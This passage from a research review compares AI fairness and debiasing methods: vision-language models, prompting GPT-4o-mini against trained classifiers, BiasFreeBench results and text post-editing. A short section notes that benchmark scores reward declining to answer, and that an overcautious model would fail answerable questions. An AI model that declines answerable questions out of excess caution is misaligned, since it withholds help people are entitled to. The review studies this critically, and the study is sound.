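Running the same number of searches for each method still doesn't make the tuning effort perfectly equal, because a method with more settings of its own has a larger space to search. Good validation results are also partly luck. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was more accurate than the ordinary model for both groups on all seven data sets in validation, but on only two in testing. RandAugment kept its advantage on all seven.

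### Models that answer questions about pictures

Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which reply in text to questions about an image. They used models released by early 2025, without further training, and asked questions such as whether the person in the photo had wavy hair.

Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. Averaged over five data sets, the LLaVA family's accuracy gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points as the models grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, while the Gemma 3 family's gap fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points between its smallest and largest versions.

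The choice of metric matters at least as much for images as for tabular data. On CelebA, the largest LLaVA model scored 97 on equalised odds and 92 on demographic parity, compared with 82 and 67 for the ordinary classifier. But its accuracy was only 45%, compared with 87% for the classifier, and its accuracy gap was 21 points, compared with 7, so it probably gave most people the same answer.

### Language models against trained classifiers

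Earlier comparisons used ordinary classifiers for lending and court predictions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make these predictions more fairly. It used six tasks: Adult by sex and by race, COMPAS by sex and by race, and a set of 30,000 credit records by sex and by age.

The researchers compared eight methods for trained classifiers with eight methods for GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. The classifier methods included adversarial debiasing, reject option classification, equalised-odds post-processing and MirrorFair, and each was applied to four kinds of model. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers turned each record into a sentence listing a person's features and put 16 solved examples before it. The eight GPT-4o-mini methods differ in how they choose these examples. One picks them at random, one changes some of their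 labels, three fix the mix of groups and outcomes, and three use an evolutionary search for examples that give fair and accurate answers.

Li and colleagues scored both sides on the same three gaps. These are the averages over each side's eight methods, with trained classifiers first:

| Task | Selection rate | TPR | Average of TPR and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.108 / 0.154 | 0.093 / 0.103 | 0.068 / 0.085 |
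| Adult, race | 0.060 / 0.106 | 0.063 / 0.070 | 0.042 / 0.066 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.127 / 0.131 | 0.092 / 0.131 | 0.111 / 0.122 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.116 / 0.389 | 0.095 / 0.491 | 0.105 / 0.397 |
| Credit, sex | 0.012 / 0.037 | 0.007 / 0.046 | 0.015 / 0.043 |
| Credit, age | 0.035 / 0.068 | 0.020 / 0.073 | 0.036 / 0.067 |

Trained classifiers had the smaller average gap in all 18 fairness comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. They were also significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score.

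Li and colleagues report that the trained classifiers' gaps were 48% to 60% smaller overall, but COMPAS by race accounts for much of this difference. Without that task, the gaps were 29% to 35% smaller. Before any intervention, GPT-4o-mini with no examples already had a TPR gap of 0.78 on that task, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary classifiers. The comparison therefore also has the problem of unequal base models that Cruz and Hardt criticised.

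Averages over eight methods also don't show which single method a developer should use. On COMPAS by sex, a prompt with a balanced mix of examples had a selection gap of 0.015 and an accuracy of 64.0%. Equalised-odds post-processing, the fairest of the trained classifiers there, had a gap of 0.040 and an accuracy of 60.9%. But on COMPAS by race, the same prompt left a selection gap of 0.55.

The three metrics overlap, so the 18 comparisons are not independent evidence. Six come from the credit data, where the ordinary classifiers' selection gaps were already only 0.02 and 0.05. The metrics are absolute gaps, so they do not show which group a model favours or whether a gap shrank through levelling down, and none of them measures precision.

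### More data and different test sets

The language model was given 16 examples, while the classifiers trained on 80% of each data set, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on all the training data. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a specific task. Fine-tuning combined with pre-processing reduced the three gaps by 42% to 54% compared with prompting. The fine-tuned models had smaller average gaps than the trained classifiers in 11 of the 18 comparisons, though none of these differences was significant. Each run cost about $8 and took just over an hour.

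Stronger models did not change the result when the researchers used prompts alone. On the Adult dataset, trained classifiers were significantly better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 46 of 56 comparisons. Developers have released more capable models since.

Earlier studies reported good results for fair prompting. Li and colleagues attribute these results largely to those studies' test sets, which contained equal numbers of each combination of group and outcome. When they replaced such a set with a random sample of the same size, the language model's average selection gap rose by 138% and its TPR gap by 50%.

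The first increase is expected, because a balanced test set gives both groups the same base rate. The TPR gap does not depend on base rates, and its increase may be partly noise. Each test set had 512 people. A balanced one includes 128 high-earning women, while a random sample of Adult includes about 19, and even fewer high earners from racial minorities. Absolute gaps measured on so few people tend to be too large.

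### Prompting and training on one bias score

Most people use language models to get written answers rather than to predict income from a record, and a conversation has no selection rates to compare. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on seven language models in *BiasFreeBench* and scored the answers on one measure.

Part of their test came from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asks who is productive. Nothing in the text settles this, so the right response is to decline to choose. The Bias-Free Score is the share of answers that do not follow the stereotype:

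score = (answers against the stereotype + answers that decline to choose) / all answers.

The other part has about 10,000 five-turn conversations, each scored on its last answer. Automated judges classified the answers. When people checked answers by hand, they agreed with the judges on every BBQ answer and on 94% of the conversation answers.

Four of the methods only change the prompt. The other four change the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers that contradict stereotypes, while direct preference optimisation also penalises the stereotyped answer. The task-vector method trains a deliberately biased copy and subtracts what the copy learned. Safe RLHF rewards answers for being both helpful and harmless. These are the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

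| Method | Declined (BBQ) | Against stereotype (BBQ) | Score, BBQ | Score, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 33.4 | 44.3 | 58.8 |
| Warning about bias in the prompt | 10.0 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 94.2 |
| Request to recheck the answer for bias | 28.2 | 30.2 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Model rewrites the question first | 68.3 | 12.4 | 80.7 | 66.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias | 77.6 | 9.6 | 87.2 | 95.2 |
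| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.9 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 65.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 10.3 | 33.1 | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Task vector | 42.8 | 21.7 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.0 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 44.4 |

Prompting did better than training on average for every model tested with both. The rankings of methods within each of these two approaches were less stable. A simple warning barely helped on BBQ but came second on the conversations. Rewriting the question came second on BBQ and fourth on the conversations, where the longer text made rewriting harder.

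Much of the improvement on BBQ came from declining to answer. Xu and colleagues used only the questions that have no answer in the text, so a model that always declined would score 100%. BBQ also has questions that the text does answer, and a model that had become too cautious would fail those.

The score also gives full marks for bias against the stereotype. BBQ's own measure subtracts answers that go against the stereotype from answers that follow it, so a model with no preference scores zero. Xu and colleagues found that prompting still came out ahead on a rescaled version of this measure, but they treat higher values as better even though an unbiased model scores 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 57% when asked to recheck its answers, which reflects a bias against the stereotype, since it contradicted the stereotype in 36% of cases and followed it in 21%.

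### Whether each method met its own target

Three of the training methods used StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences and their opposites, to train models to prefer one kind of sentence to the other. Xu and colleagues did not test for that preference. Supervised fine-tuning may have succeeded at its own task and still failed on BBQ, because its training data had no examples of declining to answer. Safe RLHF also trains for helpfulness, which may discourage a model from declining. Asking a model to recheck its answer was the method that best matched BBQ, since earlier work on it had also used BBQ's unanswerable questions.

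Fine-tuning and preference optimisation were tuned equally only in that they used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and the best values may differ between them. Xu and colleagues also checked whether training damaged the models' other abilities. The task vector, the strongest training method on BBQ, lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday reasoning by 13 points and Llama 3.1's by 34. They did not run this check on the prompts, so the comparison omits any similar harm from prompting.

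Debiasing can make a language model much less accurate. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which tests how models link pronouns to people, one debiasing prompt cut a model's bias score from 28 to 18 but also cut its accuracy from 93% to 77%. A plain instruction to avoid bias made another model slightly more biased, and no prompt worked consistently across models. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) makes a broader comparison between a new method and eleven earlier prompting, training and output-steering methods, and it tests reasoning as well as bias.

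### Editing finished text

A company that uses someone else's language model may be able to change only the finished text. Tunazzina Islam (2026), who was not involved in the comparison of 18 classifiers, tested this kind of post-processing in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* and scored it on both its own target and a separate measure. The test used 660 pairs of messages about climate change, each with one written for men and one for women, and 1,980 pairs for different age groups.

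The target was an index of persuasive language that adds up scores for agency, certainty and commands. One language model rewrote a message to bring its index closer to that of its paired message, and a second chose which rewrites to keep. A third model, not used in either step, rated from 0 to 3 how much the two final messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, forcefulness and warmth toward their audiences.

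Always editing the message with the lower index reduced the average rating by 0.009 for gender, which could be chance, and by 0.018 for age. Choosing which of the two messages to edit worked better, reducing the rating by 0.022 for gender and 0.026 for age. All four reductions are tiny on a scale of three points.

Islam found that shrinking the gap in the index increased the rated difference between messages, and the result held with a second, unrelated evaluator model. Three of the four rated qualities overlap with what the index counts, so an edit can improve one measure of bias and worsen another even when the two are closely related.
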